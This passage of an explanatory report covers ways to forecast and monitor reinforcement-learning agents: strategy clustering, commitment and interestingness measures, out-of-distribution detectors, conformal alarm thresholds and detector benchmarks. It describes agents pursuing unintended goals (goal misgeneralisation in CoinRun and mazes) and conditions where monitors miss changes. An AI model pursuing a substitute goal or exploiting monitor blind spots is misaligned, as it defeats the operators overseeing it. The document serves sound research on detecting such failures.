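However, part of this result comes from the way Allen chose the number of groups. The usual approach is to plot the total distance between the games and their group centres against the number of groups, and look for the point where adding more groups stops reducing it much. This gave a range of 9 to 14 groups. Allen then picked 13 because it gave the most uniform outcomes within each group, so that uniformity isn't independent evidence that strategy predicts outcome. Adding groups also tends to make each group more uniform, because smaller groups have less room for mixed outcomes, and a group with only one game always has a single outcome.

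The groups also use activations from the whole game, including its last seconds, which show either the final approach before a capture or the target disappearing into the distance as it escapes. Predicting the outcome would require identifying the strategy from the early part of the game.

Starting conditions offer another explanation. In many of the head-on games, the pursuer started ahead of the target, where even Allen's simple hand-written rule did well. The journal version of this work, *Uncovering Strategies and Commitment Through Machine Learning System Introspection* (2023), also reports that the successful head-on and L-shaped groups corresponded to favourable starting conditions. If the starting position largely determines both the strategy and the result, an operator who already knows the position learns little more from the strategy. Strategy would add predictive value if games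 with the same starting conditions but different strategies had different results.

The strongest test would be to freeze the 13 groups, assign new games to them, and check whether the capture rates hold. UMAP is poorly suited to this because, by Allen's account, it has trouble fitting new data into an existing map. This happened with Allen's obstacle-detecting ground robot, where some new images seemed to people to belong to a different strategy from the one the program had assigned.

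It can also be hard to say what a group means, as in the robot example. Allen recorded 4,096 activations per image from the network's second-to-last layer and used them to divide the images into 11 groups. People could recognise a meaning in 9 of these. The group that stood out most consisted of night images, but darkness is a condition rather than a way of recognising obstacles. The method groups images that produce similar activations, and a person still has to work out whether the similarity lies in the agent's approach or in its surroundings.

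### The commitment measure

Allen also wanted a single number for how firmly the agent sticks to a strategy, on the hypothesis that an agent that wavers is more likely to fail. The measure uses Shannon entropy, which is high when a quantity is spread evenly and low when it is concentrated in a few places. For one unit of the network over a stretch of the game, it is:

*H* = −Σ *p*ₜ ln *p*ₜ

SciPy, the software library that Allen used, first divides the unit's activation at each second by the sum of its activations over the whole stretch, which gives *p*ₜ. Allen adds up the entropies of all 702 units for the stretch from a given moment to the end of the game, and repeats this with a new starting moment every 20 seconds. Commitment is minus the largest total:

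*C* = −max Σ *H*ₙ

The largest total comes from the stretch that covers the whole game, so in practice commitment is minus the entropy of the full game.

Games that ended in capture had higher commitment than losses. Allen checked this with the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks all the games together and tests whether one group tends to rank higher. The *p*-value was 0.001 for captures against time-outs and 2 × 10⁻⁸ for captures against escapes, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the differences. Every game with a commitment above −342 ended in a capture.

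But the length of the game could produce much of this difference, because a capture ends the game immediately, while a game that times out always lasts the full 500 seconds. If a unit has the same activation for *T* seconds, each *p*ₜ is 1/*T* and its entropy is ln *T*, which is about 4.6 for a 100-second game and 6.2 for a 500-second one. With 55 such units, commitment would be about −253 in the short game and −342 in the long one, even though the units behaved the same way in both. Allen gives the same reason for the steady fall in entropy within each game, since the later stretches contain fewer seconds.

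The significance test can't rule this out, because it shows only that the groups differ, not why. Length may not be the whole explanation, since the evidence of a difference was stronger for escapes than for time-outs, which are the longest games. That comparison is only suggestive, because *p*-values also depend on the number of games of each kind. Comparing all games over their first minute would remove the effect of length.

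The measure also probably does not capture wavering at all. A unit with steady activation gets the highest possible entropy, and one that switches on for a single second gets zero. Entropy ignores order, so a unit that is on for the first 50 seconds of a 100-second game gets the same score, ln 50, as one that switches on and off every second. Allen preferred entropy to the standard deviation because a regular cycle ought to count as more committed than random fluctuation, but entropy gives both the same score if they contain the same values.

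The cut-off of −342 came from the same games that it separates. It is roughly the highest commitment in any losing game, and such a cut-off exists whenever the game with the highest commitment is a win. If the next losing game resembles *n* earlier ones, it has a 1 in *n* + 1 chance of having a higher commitment than all of them. That chance is small when *n* is large, but the calculation does not hold if conditions change.

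Two strategies go against the general pattern. Games in Strategy 1 had high commitment but often ended in escapes, because the pursuer followed a straight line in chases it could not win. Games in Strategy 10 had jagged paths and low commitment, but all of them ended in captures.

The measure needs the activations up to the end of the game, so an operator could not use it during a chase. Allen acknowledges this and suggests building a separate program to predict commitment while the agent is running.

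### Measures that work at every step

Researchers at SRI International, a non-profit research institute that DARPA also funded, designed measures that each give a score between −1 and 1 at every step of a run, using only the data available so far. Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio (2022), in *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call them "interestingness" measures because an unusual value should prompt a person to look closer.

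Confidence measures how strongly the policy favours some actions over others. It also uses entropy, but only for the probabilities of the *n* actions available at one moment, and divides the result by its maximum possible value, ln *n*:

*C* = 1 − 2*J*, where *J* = −(1 / ln *n*) Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

Suppose an agent has four actions with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 and its maximum is ln 4, or 1.39, so *J* is 0.68 and confidence is about −0.36. With probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, confidence is about 0.76. If the other three actions are equally likely, the favourite needs a probability of about 81% for confidence to reach zero. An agent that gives two actions a probability of 0.5 each and rules out the other two also scores zero, well above the agent with a 70% favourite. Confidence therefore partly measures how many actions the agent has ruled out.

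Goal conduciveness measures whether the agent's prospects are improving. It uses the critic's value estimate *V*, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 over all the recorded runs, and its rate of change over the last few steps:

*G* = sin(arctan(100 × d*V*/d*t*))

The sine and arctangent keep goal conduciveness between −1 and 1. It is 0.71 if the rescaled value rises by 0.01 in a step, and about 0.10 if the value rises by 0.001. A sudden fall suggests that something has gone wrong, at least judging by the critic's estimates.

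Incongruity measures how far events depart from what the critic expected:

*I* = *r*ₜ + γ*V*(*s*ₜ) − *V*(*s*ₜ₋₁)

The team divides the result by the range of rewards in the task. Suppose the critic estimates the value of the present state at 10 and the next state at 6, and the step between them brings no reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, incongruity before scaling is 0.99 × 6 − 10 = −4.06, so events turned out much worse than expected.

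This measure detects sudden shortfalls in reward better than lasting ones. If the critic wrongly values every state at 10 and the agent never earns anything, incongruity is only −0.1 at each step. Witty and colleagues' Amidar agents, which always overestimated their future rewards in altered games, might therefore have produced only a weak signal.

The other two measures are value and riskiness. Value is the critic's estimate, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Riskiness is meant to show how much depends on choosing the right action. For the type of agent in this experiment, it compares the probabilities of the two most likely actions, so it is usually close to confidence.

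### What the measures revealed in StarCraft II

Sequeira and colleagues tried the measures on an agent that commands a small army in the strategy game StarCraft II. The agent has to destroy an enemy command centre at the top of the map. On the way, it can attack two side buildings, and it usually receives reinforcements if it defeats a building's defenders. A captured factory provides siege tanks, and a captured starport provides Banshees, aircraft that can fly over obstacles and that the command centre's defenders cannot shoot down.

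The team ran the trained agent 1,000 times from random starting situations. It destroyed the command centre in 36% of runs, lost all its units in 25% and ran out of time in 39%. At every step of each run, the team recorded 13 scores: the five measures, plus confidence and riskiness scores for each of the four unit types.

To compare runs of different lengths, the team used dynamic time warping, which stretches parts of two runs so that similar moments line up before it measures the difference between them. A second program then merged the most similar runs into groups. The team chose the number of groups by checking how much closer each run was to its own group than to the others. Unlike Allen's choice of 13, this didn't take the outcomes into account. The best division had eight groups, but one of them held a single run, so the team analysed the second-best, which had seven. The scores are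 averages for each group:

| What happened in the group | Value | Confidence | Goal conduciveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marauders attack the command centre or a side building and fail | −0.48 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Marauders win siege tanks, then wander | −0.71 | −0.37 | 0.00 |
| Marines attack an unprotected command centre, or die attacking a side building | −0.39 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Marines win siege tanks, then die attacking another side building while the tanks wander | −0.69 | −0.26 | 0.00 |
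| Marines win Banshees, which destroy the command centre | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| The same, but all the Marines die (three runs) | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| Marines destroy both side buildings, win siege tanks, then wander | −0.65 | −0.25 | 0.02 |

The broadest split between the groups came from the starting infantry, which was Marauders or Marines. The most useful finding is that in all three groups where the agent won siege tanks, confidence was negative and the army ended up wandering about. The tanks should have made the army stronger, but the agent had evidently not learned to use them. An engineer can respond by giving the agent more training with tanks, and an operator can expect trouble after the agent captures a factory. Neither could have learned this from the overall success rate of 36%.

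As in the pursuit game, the groups closely follow conditions that an operator can already see, here the types of unit in play. The team did not test whether the groups predict the outcomes of new runs. The groups can still help people notice conditions that nobody had thought to put on a performance map.

The scores can also flag a single moment. In one run, the agent's confidence in using its Banshees fell sharply at about step 85. The replay showed that the Banshees had turned away from the command centre to help ground units fighting nearby. The team suggested keeping ground units out of combat once the agent has aircraft. In *IxDRL*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2023) later released the measures as a toolkit that works with many reinforcement-learning methods.

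### Skilful pursuit of the wrong goal

The agent with the siege tanks failed because it didn't know what to do. An agent can also fail through goal misgeneralisation, in which it keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. Reaching the coin and going right had earned the same reward throughout training, so nothing forced the agent to learn the difference.

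The same thing happened in other games. An agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze still went there when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent earned rewards for opening chests in a maze where keys were scarce. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

Goal misgeneralisation is hard to predict with the strategy measures described so far. When an agent runs past the coin, its activations are probably much the same as in a successful training run, so clustering might give both runs the same label and predict success for both. Confidence could stay high because the agent can still run and jump. Goal conduciveness could be misleading, since it depends on the critic's value estimates, which may reflect the wrong goal.

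Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no noticeable difference. Goal conduciveness would therefore tend to show progress as the agent ran past the coin. Incongruity would stay low while the agent stood at the end wall, because the critic's estimates would remain high.

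Comparing the images is a good test, though, because it changes one feature that should matter and checks whether the estimate changes too. An engineer who found that the coin made no difference to the estimate could have predicted failures before seeing the agent miss a coin.

Even so, the critic's goal can differ from the agent's. When the team made the end wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, although the critic gave the highest value to the position just in front of it. The policy had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to favour the wall. The critic's value falls as the agent continues past the wall, so goal conduciveness and incongruity should both turn negative. These measures could therefore detect this kind of disagreement between critic and policy, which is a warning sign.

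### Tests that tell goals apart

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal way to tell a misdirected agent from an incapable one. It compares two explanations of a recorded path τ:

*p*(τ | agent) = Σ *p*(τ | *R*) *p*(*R*) and *p*(τ | device) = Σ *p*(τ | *d*) *p*(*d*)

One score adds up how well each possible goal *R* explains the agent's path, weighted by how plausible that goal was beforehand. A second score does the same for fixed rules of behaviour, *d*, that pursue no goal. If the agent earns little reward but goals explain its path better than fixed rules do, it is pursuing a goal other than the one it was rewarded for, and the best-fitting *R* suggests what that goal is.

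In a small grid, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the goal's old location was pursuing a goal. For an agent that had memorised one route and got lost when it started elsewhere, the probability was 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical as environments grow because there are too many possible goals.

A readable policy can show where an agent will fail without any calculation. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree, trained in a grid where the goal and a patch of lava never moved. It was clear from reading the tree that the agent had learned to solve only that layout, and tests with other layouts could then check this. Large neural networks can't be read this way, so their designers have to rely on tests.

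The tests only help if they include situations in which the intended goal and its substitute require different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls these "distinguishing" levels and proves that an agent can learn the wrong goal if such levels are too rare in training. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and only one maze in 1,000 has its cheese away from the corner. Always going to the corner then lowers an agent's average return by at most 0.001, and ordinary training may never correct a loss that small. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

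Abdel Sadek and colleagues find levels that distinguish the intended goal from a wrong one by searching for high regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent gets. A program that searches for high regret will place the cheese away from the corner for as long as the agent ignores the cheese. The team used this search for training, and their agents misgeneralised less than agents trained on randomly drawn levels, though some still misgeneralised. A tester could use the same search to expose a wrong goal. The search requires a simulator that can produce the revealing levels and a reward that remains correct in them.

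Another approach is to let the agent choose between objects. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Some agents then went through a second stage of training with a different object. Afterwards, the researchers put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, with 100 runs for each of 276 pairs. If an agent's preferences are consistent, one score per object should be enough to predict its choices:

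P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B))

For example, if object A scores one point higher than object B, the agent picks A about 73% of the time. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three-quarters of the data, then predicted which object the agents would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time, so testing some choices can tell us a good deal about untested ones.

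The researchers also predicted preferences from training history alone. In their model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises the values of the goal's features until the goal reaches a fixed total. Suppose that total is 1 and, in a simplified version of the model, the network learns all features equally easily. An agent that first learns to reach a red cross will value "red" and "cross" at 0.5 each. If it then trains on a black cross, the new goal starts at 0.5 because of its shape. Training adds the missing 0.5 in equal parts to the two features, bringing "cross" to 0.75 and "black" to 0.25. The black cross is now worth 1 and the red cross 1.25, so the model predicts that the agent will prefer the red cross, even though it was trained more recently on the black one.

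The full model also allows for features that the network learns more easily or confuses with each other. It uses 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents. When Brown and Young fitted it only to one-stage agents, it predicted the preferences of two-stage agents better than every alternative they tried, including a version based only on the last goal. A version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well, so the order seems to matter less than which goals the agent was trained on.

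All these agents had the same type of network and were tested in small mazes, so the fitted numbers may not apply to other agents. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the yellow gem 89% of the time. An engineer therefore has to run the choice test on a particular agent to find out which feature it follows.

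## Detecting unfamiliar conditions during operation

A performance map helps only while the agent stays in conditions that someone has tested. To detect when the agent has left those conditions, an operator can run a monitor, a program that tracks the agent and raises an alarm when a score passes a threshold. The most direct kind of monitor scores how much the current input differs from the training data. Researchers call input unlike the training data out-of-distribution, and they call this kind of monitor an out-of-distribution detector.

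To build a detector, engineers record the agent in ordinary runs, fit the detector to most of the recordings, and use the rest to choose an alarm threshold. At run time, the detector scores each new input and raises an alarm if the score is above the threshold. The approach is attractive mainly because it needs no examples of failures or unfamiliar conditions, and nobody can collect examples of them all in advance.

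Researchers usually grade a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen score from changed conditions is higher than a randomly chosen score from ordinary ones. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC doesn't depend on the alarm threshold, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise the alarm too late if its threshold is set too high.

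### Counting similar past cases

Allen gave the simulated ground robot a memory of its training. The topic model described earlier turns each camera image into a mixture of topics, and the system stores the mixture for every training image. It then measures how far the present mixture, *P*, is from each stored mixture, *Q*, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

*D*(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) ln(*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*))

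The sum runs over the topics *x*. The divergence is zero when two mixtures are identical and grows as they differ more. For example, if the present image is 60% topic 3, 30% topic 9 and 10% topic 16, and a stored image has the same topics at 50%, 40% and 10%, the divergence is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.4) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1), or about 0.02. If the stored image has them at 10%, 10% and 80%, the divergence is about 1.20.

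The system counts the stored training images that are close enough to the current one and shows the operator the total. For one image, it found 8,312 and labelled the situation "familiar". Searching 10,000 stored images and making the system's other predictions took less than two seconds in total.

Allen simulated the camera falling out of its housing to test whether the count of similar past images would reveal a fault. The count dropped from about 10,000 to about 200, although nobody had taught the system to recognize a loose camera. One test with a large fault doesn't show how well the count detects smaller faults, or how often it would drop when nothing is wrong.

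The frozen topics are another weakness. The model has to use them to describe even objects that never appeared in training, so a scene may seem more familiar than it is. The method also examines one image at a time, so it misses changes in dynamics.

### Comparing predictions with events

To catch such changes, some detectors use a learned world model, also called a dynamics model, to predict the next state. They treat a large prediction error as a sign of unfamiliar conditions. For example, if damage halved the pursuer's turning rate, the model would predict a turn of 30 degrees but the heading would change by only 15. The error would be large even if the states before and after the turn both looked ordinary.

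Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, built a detector of this kind called PEDM. It consists of five neural networks, each trained on a different random sample of the agent's ordinary transitions (a transition is a step from one state to the next). For every number in the next state, each network outputs a mean and a variance, which together describe a range of likely outcomes. The detector draws 200 possible next states from each network and keeps the smallest error among the 1,000:

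score = minᵢ (1/*m*) Σⱼ (*p*ᵢⱼ − *s*ⱼ)²

Here *p*ᵢⱼ is the *j*-th number in the *i*-th predicted state, *s*ⱼ is the number that actually occurred, and *m* is how many numbers the state contains. Because the score uses the smallest error, a transition counts as familiar if at least one prediction is close, which allows for outcomes that vary by chance. The team found that using the smallest error worked better than using the average, median or largest error.

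Haider and colleagues also tried scoring how widely the networks' predictions varied, without comparing them with the outcome. This gave AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.74 on four simulated robot tasks, compared with 0.85 to 0.96 for prediction error. They suspect that the networks often make the same mistake with the same confidence. Agreement among networks trained on the same data is therefore weak evidence that conditions are familiar.

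In these tests, the team changed the weight of the robot's body, distorted its actions or pushed it with a constant force. In CartPole, the pole-balancing task, the agent corrected for severe disturbances so well that the cart and pole stayed in ordinary positions. Six detectors that used only the states scored between 0.39 and 0.55. PEDM, which also uses the agent's actions, scored 0.96 because those actions no longer had their usual effects. When the changes were only about 1%, PEDM did little better than guessing on any task, but these changes hardly affected the agent's reward.

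A dynamics model can fail to flag a state the agent rarely met in training if the agent's actions there still have predictable effects. In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) call this state-based unfamiliarity, a category that also includes states where what happens next is highly random. They distinguish it from environment-based unfamiliarity, which is a change in dynamics.

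One detector, built from five conditional variational autoencoders, is designed to detect both unfamiliar states and changes in the environment. Each network compresses the new state into a short code and then rebuilds it, using the previous state as a cue. The networks rebuild common transitions accurately and rare ones poorly, so a large rebuilding error can indicate either condition.

Prashant and colleagues tested the detector on four tasks, with 2,000 runs of each. It scored between 0.77 and 0.94 on unfamiliar states and between 0.73 and 0.81 on changed environments, where it beat PEDM on all four tasks. But when the change was a random disturbance to the agent's actions, DEXTER, an earlier detector that calculates 794 statistics from recent observations, did better on three of the four tasks.

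### Two statistics instead of a model

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, replaced DEXTER's 794 statistics with two. Their detector takes the last ten values of each number in the observation. The first statistic is the average of these values. The second measures how similar the latest value is to the nine before it:

*k* = *s* exp(−*d*/σ²)

*d* is the sum of the squared differences between the latest value and each of the other nine. The constant *s* is 1.5, and the team adjusts σ for each task. If σ is 3 and a sensor gives the same reading ten times, *d* is 0 and *k* is 1.5. If the tenth reading jumps by 1, *d* becomes 9 and *k* falls to 0.55, while the average moves by only 0.1. If all ten readings are too high by 1, *k* stays at 1.5 but the average rises by 1. Using both statistics can therefore reveal changes that would barely show in one alone.

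An isolation forest turns the two statistics into a score. It is a collection of trees that split the training data at random values, and an unusual data point tends to end up alone after a few splits. DEEDEE trains one forest for each number in the observation and averages their scores.

DEEDEE took about 2 seconds to train, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER. In 24 tests with noise that carried over from one step to the next, as it might with a failing sensor, DEEDEE's average AUROC was 0.82, compared with 0.75 for DEXTER and 0.60 for PEDM.

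The team also repeated Haider and colleagues' tests on Reacher, a task in which a robot arm reaches for a target. DEEDEE is faster than PEDM but was less accurate on four of the five severe disturbances, where it scored between 0.65 and 0.72 and PEDM scored between 0.95 and 0.99. DEEDEE doesn't use the agent's actions, so it can't check whether those actions had their usual effects.

### Choosing the threshold

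Haider and colleagues set the threshold at the highest score from ordinary runs. They evaluated the detector by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when the detector misses changes or raises false alarms. The F1 was 0.92 for CartPole but only 0.60 for HalfCheetah, a running task. HalfCheetah runs are five times as long, so there were more chances for one unusually high score to set a threshold that later scores rarely exceeded.

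Conformal calibration sets the threshold at a chosen rank instead. It comes from conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, according to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026). The engineer collects *n* scores from ordinary conditions, leaving out any data used to fit the detector, and chooses an error level α. The threshold is the score with this rank, counting from the smallest:

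⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. With 99 calibration scores and an error level of 5%, the rank is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score. This works because a new score from the same conditions is equally likely to take any place from 1st to 100th when all 100 scores are ranked from smallest to largest. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks 96th or higher, which has a 5 in 100 chance.

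*Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) gives the general result that the chance of exceeding the threshold is at most α for any number of calibration scores with any distribution, even if the detector is poor. But with fewer than 19 scores and an error level of 5%, the formula gives a rank higher than the number of scores. The version in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) adds infinity to the end of the list, so the threshold would be infinite and the detector would never raise an alarm.

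Calibrating the alarm threshold on whole runs is more useful than calibrating it on single steps. If 5% of ordinary steps exceed the threshold, an ordinary 500-step run will produce 25 false alarms on average. Calibrating on the highest score from each of 99 ordinary runs instead ensures that at most 5% of new ordinary runs will set off any alarm.

The argument assumes that the calibration scores and the new score are exchangeable, which *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) defines as having a joint probability that does not depend on their order. Scores from independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable, but scores from before and after a change in conditions generally are not, because the later scores may tend to be higher.

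A distribution shift therefore removes the guarantee. If engineers calibrate a detector by day and use it at night, every night run might set off an alarm, even if the agent works perfectly. Gradual change causes the same problem. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) describes a real data set in which prediction intervals designed to contain 90% of outcomes contained far fewer for a long stretch. A version of the method adapted to such drift stayed close to 90%.

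Even without a shift, the 5% rate of needless alarms is an average, like the figures in a performance map. If one run in ten takes place at night, the detector could raise needless alarms in half of the night runs and in none of the others, and the average would still be 5%. The guarantee also doesn't cover how many unfamiliar runs the detector catches. A detector that scored every run at random would keep needless alarms to 5%, but it would also catch only 5% of the unfamiliar runs.

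Prashant and colleagues instead say their method is guaranteed to detect unfamiliar transitions at a true-positive rate of 1 − δ, where δ is chosen in advance. With δ at 5%, the threshold is the 5th percentile of errors from the training environment. The detector flags a transition when none of its five networks has an error below this threshold.

A single-network detector that flags every transition with an error above the lowest 5% of familiar errors would catch at least 95% of unfamiliar transitions, provided that their errors are generally at least as high as those of familiar ones. Calibration on ordinary data can't confirm that assumption. The same threshold would also flag 95% of familiar transitions. Using five networks gives each transition more chances to pass, but the detector would still flag at least 75% of familiar ones, and the guaranteed detection rate could fall to 75%. Prashant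 and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-positive rate.

### Eight detectors on the same changes

Each of these teams found that its own detector did best overall in its own tests, so a comparison by researchers with no detector of their own is valuable. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew published one, *OOD-RL-Bench*, in July 2026. They used an agent that had learned to land a simulated spacecraft in LunarLander, a standard task in which the agent observes eight numbers and chooses among four engine commands. They fitted eight detectors to 30 ordinary runs, then tested them on 20 runs for each of nine kinds of change. Each change began a third of the way through the run.

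PEDM had the best average AUROC, 0.874. A detector using statistics from a sliding window of recent data came second with 0.839. Third, with 0.730, was a density estimate, which gives a high score to states far from most of the training states. The other five included an autoencoder, disagreement among several networks and a running total of deviations from normal, and they averaged between 0.495 and 0.720. No detector was best at everything. The last column shows how many ordinary scores would also exceed a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the changed ones:

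| Change | Best detector | AUROC | Ordinary scores flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the readings | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0% |
| Readings shuffled in time | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0% |
| Readings drop to zero at random | Window statistics | 0.998 | 0% |
| Readings shift and spread out | Density estimate | 0.997 | 1% |
| Every movement is too large | PEDM | 0.927 | 17% |
| Engine repeats an old command | Density estimate | 0.919 | 51% |
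| Movements grow too large gradually | PEDM | 0.869 | 49% |
| Readings arrive late | PEDM | 0.697 | 85% |
| Movements are too large only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 88% |

All the detectors did badly on the last two changes, late readings and a fault that appears only after one particular command. A late reading is a real state from up to ten steps earlier, so it looks normal unless it is compared with the agent's latest actions. The fault leaves most steps unaffected. Detection also depends on the size of the change. PEDM's AUROC was 0.927 when every movement was 2.2 times its normal size, but only 0.608 at 1.15 times.

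A detector with a high AUROC could still raise alarms late. PEDM took an average of 272 steps out of a possible 334 to raise an alarm, because its threshold was the highest score from ordinary runs. When movements became too large, PEDM took 297 steps, while the window statistics took only 27 despite a slightly lower AUROC of 0.899. When the fault depended on the main engine, PEDM raised no alarm in any of the 20 runs.

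Mittag and colleagues also corrected a flaw in the usual way of testing detectors. Many researchers compare a detector's scores after a change with its scores from earlier in the same run, but those scores may rise during a run even when nothing changes. One detector, which measures how quickly similar runs diverge, achieved 0.901 on this test. When the team instead compared each score with one from the same moment of an unchanged run, its result fell to 0.539. Older results that lack this control may be too high.

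The benchmark team produced the four changes at the top of the table and the late readings by altering the recordings after the runs had finished. The agent never acted on the altered readings, so these tests measure whether a method detects a change but provide no evidence about whether the agent would have crashed.

In November 2026, the same researchers extended the comparison to 15 detectors, six tasks and ten separately trained agents per task. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) introduces their own detector, ACTI, which uses one model to predict the next state and another to infer the previous one, then compares how well the two fit. ACTI scored 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM.

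The backward model was unnecessary. A version with only the forward model had a similar AUROC and raised its alarm about two steps sooner, and the team recommends it. Averaging the score over the last 20 steps raised the AUROC by 0.040 at medium severity, and comparing each score with the normal level for that moment of the run added another 0.009. Both steps add little computation, and engineers could try them with other detectors.

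PEDM detected changes much sooner this time, after 12.5 steps on average, but its threshold was now the 95th percentile of ordinary scores, and the changes in the main comparison were easier. The main comparison included only the four changes that the team could adjust reliably in every task, which excluded late readings and faults tied to one action. In separate tests on late readings, ACTI scored only about 0.68 in both LunarLander and Breakout, a bat-and-ball game. On faults tied to one action, it scored about 0.90 in Breakout, but no detector exceeded 0.65 in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed pendulum.

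### Unfamiliar is not the same as failing

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar conditions would not be a perfect predictor of failure. An agent can succeed or fail in either kind of condition, which gives four combinations:

| Conditions | Outcome | Example | Result of a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Success | Allen's pursuer catches a slow target that starts nearby | Correctly silent |
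| Familiar | Failure | Allen's obstacle recogniser misjudges some of its own training images | Missed failure |
| Unfamiliar | Success | Haider and colleagues' CartPole agent keeps the pole balanced despite severe disturbances | False alarm |
| Unfamiliar | Failure | Sensor noise ruins a LunarLander agent's landings | Correct alarm |

These detectors are meant for cases like the lunar lander. In Haider and colleagues' tests, random noise in the lander's sensors cut its average score from 222 to −129, and PEDM detected the noise with an AUROC of 1.00.

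No threshold can catch failures in familiar conditions. The obstacle recogniser was wrong on 2,083 of its 48,034 training images. If one of those images came up again, the similarity count would find an exact match in memory and not flag it. An agent can fail in this way because the task is hard or because it learned the wrong thing. In CoinRun, for example, moving the coin doesn't change the rules of movement, so a dynamics model would be unlikely to raise an alarm when the agent ran past the coin.

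If the agent can cope with a new condition, an alarm is false because the run would have succeeded anyway. The CartPole agent lost only 2% of its reward under the severe disturbances that PEDM detected well. A higher score also doesn't necessarily mean greater danger. In one set of Reacher tests by Aljaafari and colleagues, DEEDEE's AUROC was 0.83 for noise that reduced the agent's reward by 1%, 0.87 for noise that reduced it by 25%, and 0.82 for noise that reduced it by 50%.

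Agents sometimes fail more as conditions become less familiar. When Haider and colleagues pushed the Reacher arm harder, its reward fell and the change became easier for every detector to spot. One detector, PEDM, even detected pushes that had barely begun to affect the reward, which could give an operator some warning. But the team deliberately studied changes that do more harm as they grow, and they note that an environment can in theory change drastically without affecting the reward.

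The usefulness of an alarm for unfamiliar conditions depends on how often the agent fails in each kind of condition. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs, 90 in familiar conditions and 10 in unfamiliar ones, and fails in 9 of the familiar runs and 4 of the unfamiliar ones. A detector that identifies every unfamiliar run and no familiar ones would raise ten alarms. Six of them would be for runs that succeed, and the other four would catch fewer than a third of the 13 failures. To catch the other nine, a monitor has to predict failure itself, which requires a record of how earlier runs turned out as well as what the agent encountered in them.

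## Predicting performance and strategy from current conditions

A failure predictor can work alongside a detector of unfamiliar conditions. In Allen's hypothetical example, an analyst and a program search 1,000 images for aircraft. A similarity count sets aside 100 images that are unlike anything the program trained on. Among the other 900, which look familiar, a performance predictor picks out 10 that the program will probably get wrong. The analyst checks those 110 by hand and leaves 890 to the program.

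### From stored records to a live forecast

Allen's team at BAE Systems built such a predictor, called MindfuL, for the DARPA programme. It runs beside another machine-learning system and forecasts whether that system will be right and which strategy it will use. The team demonstrated live forecasts on the simulated ground robot's obstacle recogniser, which had learned from labelled images, but Allen analysed the reinforcement-learning pursuer's games only after they had ended.

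The recogniser's performance is much easier to forecast than the pursuer's. Its answer for each image is immediately right or wrong and has no effect on the next image. The pursuer may take 500 actions before the outcome is known, and each action changes what it observes next.

MindfuL's offline training has five main steps:

1. The topic model learns its topics from the training images and reduces each image to a mixture of topics.
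2. A database stores the mixtures, with any labels that people have added, such as "dark".
3. The system marks each of the recogniser's answers right or wrong using a simulated laser scanner, which measures the true distance to the nearest obstacle. The correct answer is "blocked" if an obstacle is within 6 metres and "free" otherwise.
4. The performance predictor learns to forecast from an image's mixture whether the recogniser will be right. It also receives the recogniser's own estimate of the probability that the way is blocked.
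5. A clustering program sorts the recogniser's activations into 11 strategies, and the strategy predictor learns to forecast the strategy from the mixture.

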